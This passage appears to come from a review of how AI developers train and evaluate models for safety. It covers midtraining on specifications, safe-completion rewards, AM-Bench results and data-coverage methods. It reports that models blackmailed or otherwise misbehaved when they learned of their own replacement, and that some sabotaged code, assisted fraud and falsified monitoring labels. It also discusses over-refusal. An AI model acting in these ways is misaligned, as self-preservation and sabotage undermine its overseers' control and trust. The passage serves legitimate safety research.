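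Kutasov and colleagues tested diversity separately, using reinforcement learning on an early version of Claude Sonnet 4. The original training requests covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request or a jailbreak with a short system prompt or none. To diversify the mix, the researchers added tool definitions and more elaborate system prompts to some requests but kept the user's messages the same. Some of these system prompts described circumstances in which helping might be acceptable. The tools were never useful for answering the user's messages. The model trained on this mix improved faster on the honeypots, by a small but significant margin.

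This simple change produced a real gain, but the gain has at least two explanations. The model may have benefited from more varied data, or from data that was more similar to the honeypots, since tool definitions and detailed system prompts also make a chat request look more like one. In the example specification's terms, the original data lacked a setting, and the change supplied something close to it. The result therefore supports covering known gaps, but it is weaker evidence about unforeseen ones, for which Feng and colleagues found that varied data helped only sometimes.

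### Tests by outsiders

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check in *AM-Bench*. They wrote 35 scenarios set in seven industries and ran each one 25 times on ten released models. In each scenario, an agent doing office work discovers a threat, such as its own replacement, and an opportunity to respond with misconduct.

| Model | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0% |
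| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% |

Anthropic has used its newer methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, including Sonnet 4.6 but not Sonnet 4.5. The drop from 7.0% to 0.2% is what one would expect if those methods generalise better than training on honeypots. But the two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI's models also improved from one version to the next. A language model, GPT-5 mini, assigned the scores, which agreed substantially with a human expert's on a sample of 105 responses.

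New scenarios are needed because recent models handle the published ones too well. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), four models took no harmful action in a few runs of two of the original scenarios, but one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, misbehaved 18.5% of the time in AM-Bench. In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels for AI monitoring and coached whistleblowers. A score of zero on the blackmail test is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of misconduct.

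### The same examples, different lessons

Even a faultless set of examples can be consistent with several motives. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, where midtraining means further training on documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The first model went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

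The method also reduced agentic misconduct. The researchers wrote a specification that explains why an AI should accept its own replacement, trained models on documents about the specification, and then fine-tuned them on simple conversations that followed it. Misaligned behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning with written reasoning but without the documents left the rates at 48% and 14%. With much more fine-tuning data of this kind, Qwen3-32B's rate came close to zero without the documents, so their main benefit may be that fewer examples are needed.

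Li and colleagues also compared specifications that shared five core rules. Adding either explanations of the values behind the rules or detailed subrules of the same total length improved behaviour. Explanations were better at preventing models from misinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. Explanations therefore seem to help, but more precise rules are a serious alternative.

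Anthropic uses a similar method on Claude. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about well-behaved AIs, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In another, the benefit of training on documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on safety tasks.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found much less robust effects in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their models had to choose ships for trading voyages, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. GLM-4.5-Air was trained on documents that favoured the charter, then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%.

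The 2% had so much influence partly because the other 98% were ambiguous and only those 164 examples showed which motive should take priority. A verifier that lets bad examples make up 2% of a dataset could do similar damage if those examples all err in the same direction and few others contradict them. Talking to the model would not have revealed the problem, since it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

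Documents also taught rules less fully than examples did. Two of the charter's seven rules appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning data. GLM-4.5-Air followed these two rules 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them, and Gemma-3-27B followed them 37% and 26% of the time. Both models fully learned the other five rules, which the fine-tuning data demonstrated, with or without the documents.

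### Changing the constraint

OpenAI's safe-completion training changes the rule that each response must obey. The old rule was based on the user's apparent intent, and Yuan and colleagues show that it was brittle by comparing two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the more suspicious-sounding one.

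The new rule prohibits responses that "meaningfully facilitate" harm, meaning those that make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may describe car thieves' methods in general terms but may not give instructions. It still refuses if the user states a clear intention to cause harm.

Most of the change happens during reinforcement learning. Two reward models score each response from 0 to 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h), and the reward is h · s. Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, a general answer scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. Their rewards are 0.18, 0.6 and 0.1, so training favours the general answer. A refusal that offers useful alternatives can also earn a high reward.

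In the best-controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completions. Safe completion made responses safer when the user's intent was unclear. Otherwise, safety was about the same, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illicit activity. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

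The automatic helpfulness scores are less informative for malicious requests because the scoring guide assigns the lowest mark to a plain refusal. Among the production models, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses about biological risks as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's, but these two models differ in much more than their safety training.

OpenAI's new constraint is closer to what matters but harder to guarantee, because only a verifier, not a solver, can judge whether a response makes a crime materially easier.

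### How laboratories seek coverage

None of these accounts describes using a solver, a covering array or a sampler with a proven distribution to choose training examples. The laboratories rely on lists and taxonomies, mostly filled in by language models.

Anthropic generates its documents with a branching procedure. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as podcast transcripts, and splits them into several thousand subtypes. It then writes several documents for each subtype, and a fresh copy of Claude rewrites them before a final filter. The instructions forbid names such as Chen and Sarah, which Claude otherwise overuses. The procedure produces a wide range of documents but, like Simula's taxonomies, can miss a whole branch.

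OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published work to a coverage grid. It combined 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, with 12 domains, such as health and law. A language model wrote conversations for combinations of a trait and a domain, along with criteria for grading the responses. Replacing 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mix with this data improved results on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, 30 of them significantly, and made results significantly worse on three.

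Two further experiments suggest that not every domain needs its own examples. Data about health alone improved 17 evaluations on other subjects, and data without any health or science improved nine out of ten health evaluations. The baseline had no trait data, so the results show that adding such data helps, but not whether spreading it over 12 domains does.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* reports a failure that checking examples one at a time would miss. The researchers wanted Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a question was vague. Each training example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even for "What is 1+1?".

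They now search each dataset for such patterns before training. A language model reads batches of examples and lists recurring features, a second step merges the lists, and a third counts each feature across a larger sample. In one dataset, two kinds of opening each appeared in more than 20% of examples. Removing the examples that opened with a direct verdict on the user's premise lowered the trained model's use of that opening from 52% to 41%, and removing those that opened with emotional validation lowered the use of that opening from 26% to 20%. This search is a practical way to enforce a cap on response templates, but it depends on a language model noticing the pattern.

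OpenAI uses a more formal sampling method, called LASER, to select conversations for safety evaluation, but not for training. LASER combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models.

### How far the accounts can be checked

Most of these results come from the developers' own tests, and the data behind them are private. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on two sizes of Claude and say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. They also warn that details of Anthropic's training that they haven't documented may affect the results. Baines and colleagues, working outside the companies, based their experiments on public descriptions and can't tell how closely these match what the companies do.

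The amount of data needed is uncertain. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set had about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. Training on it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of ten kinds of misbehaviour. The released model closed 72% of the gap.

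Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure but does not give the unit. If the figure refers to examples, the production procedure uses about 36 million. The comparison favors the small set because Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and chose the one that scored best on the same kind of audit. The early version had also received some alignment training already, and nobody tested whether the gains would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

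In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers who publish rules for their models should also describe how they make the models follow those rules and report how well the models do so. For safety data, a useful report could include the number of examples for each kind of plan, the size of the drop set and the verifier's measured error rates. A developer could publish these figures without releasing any dangerous prompts.
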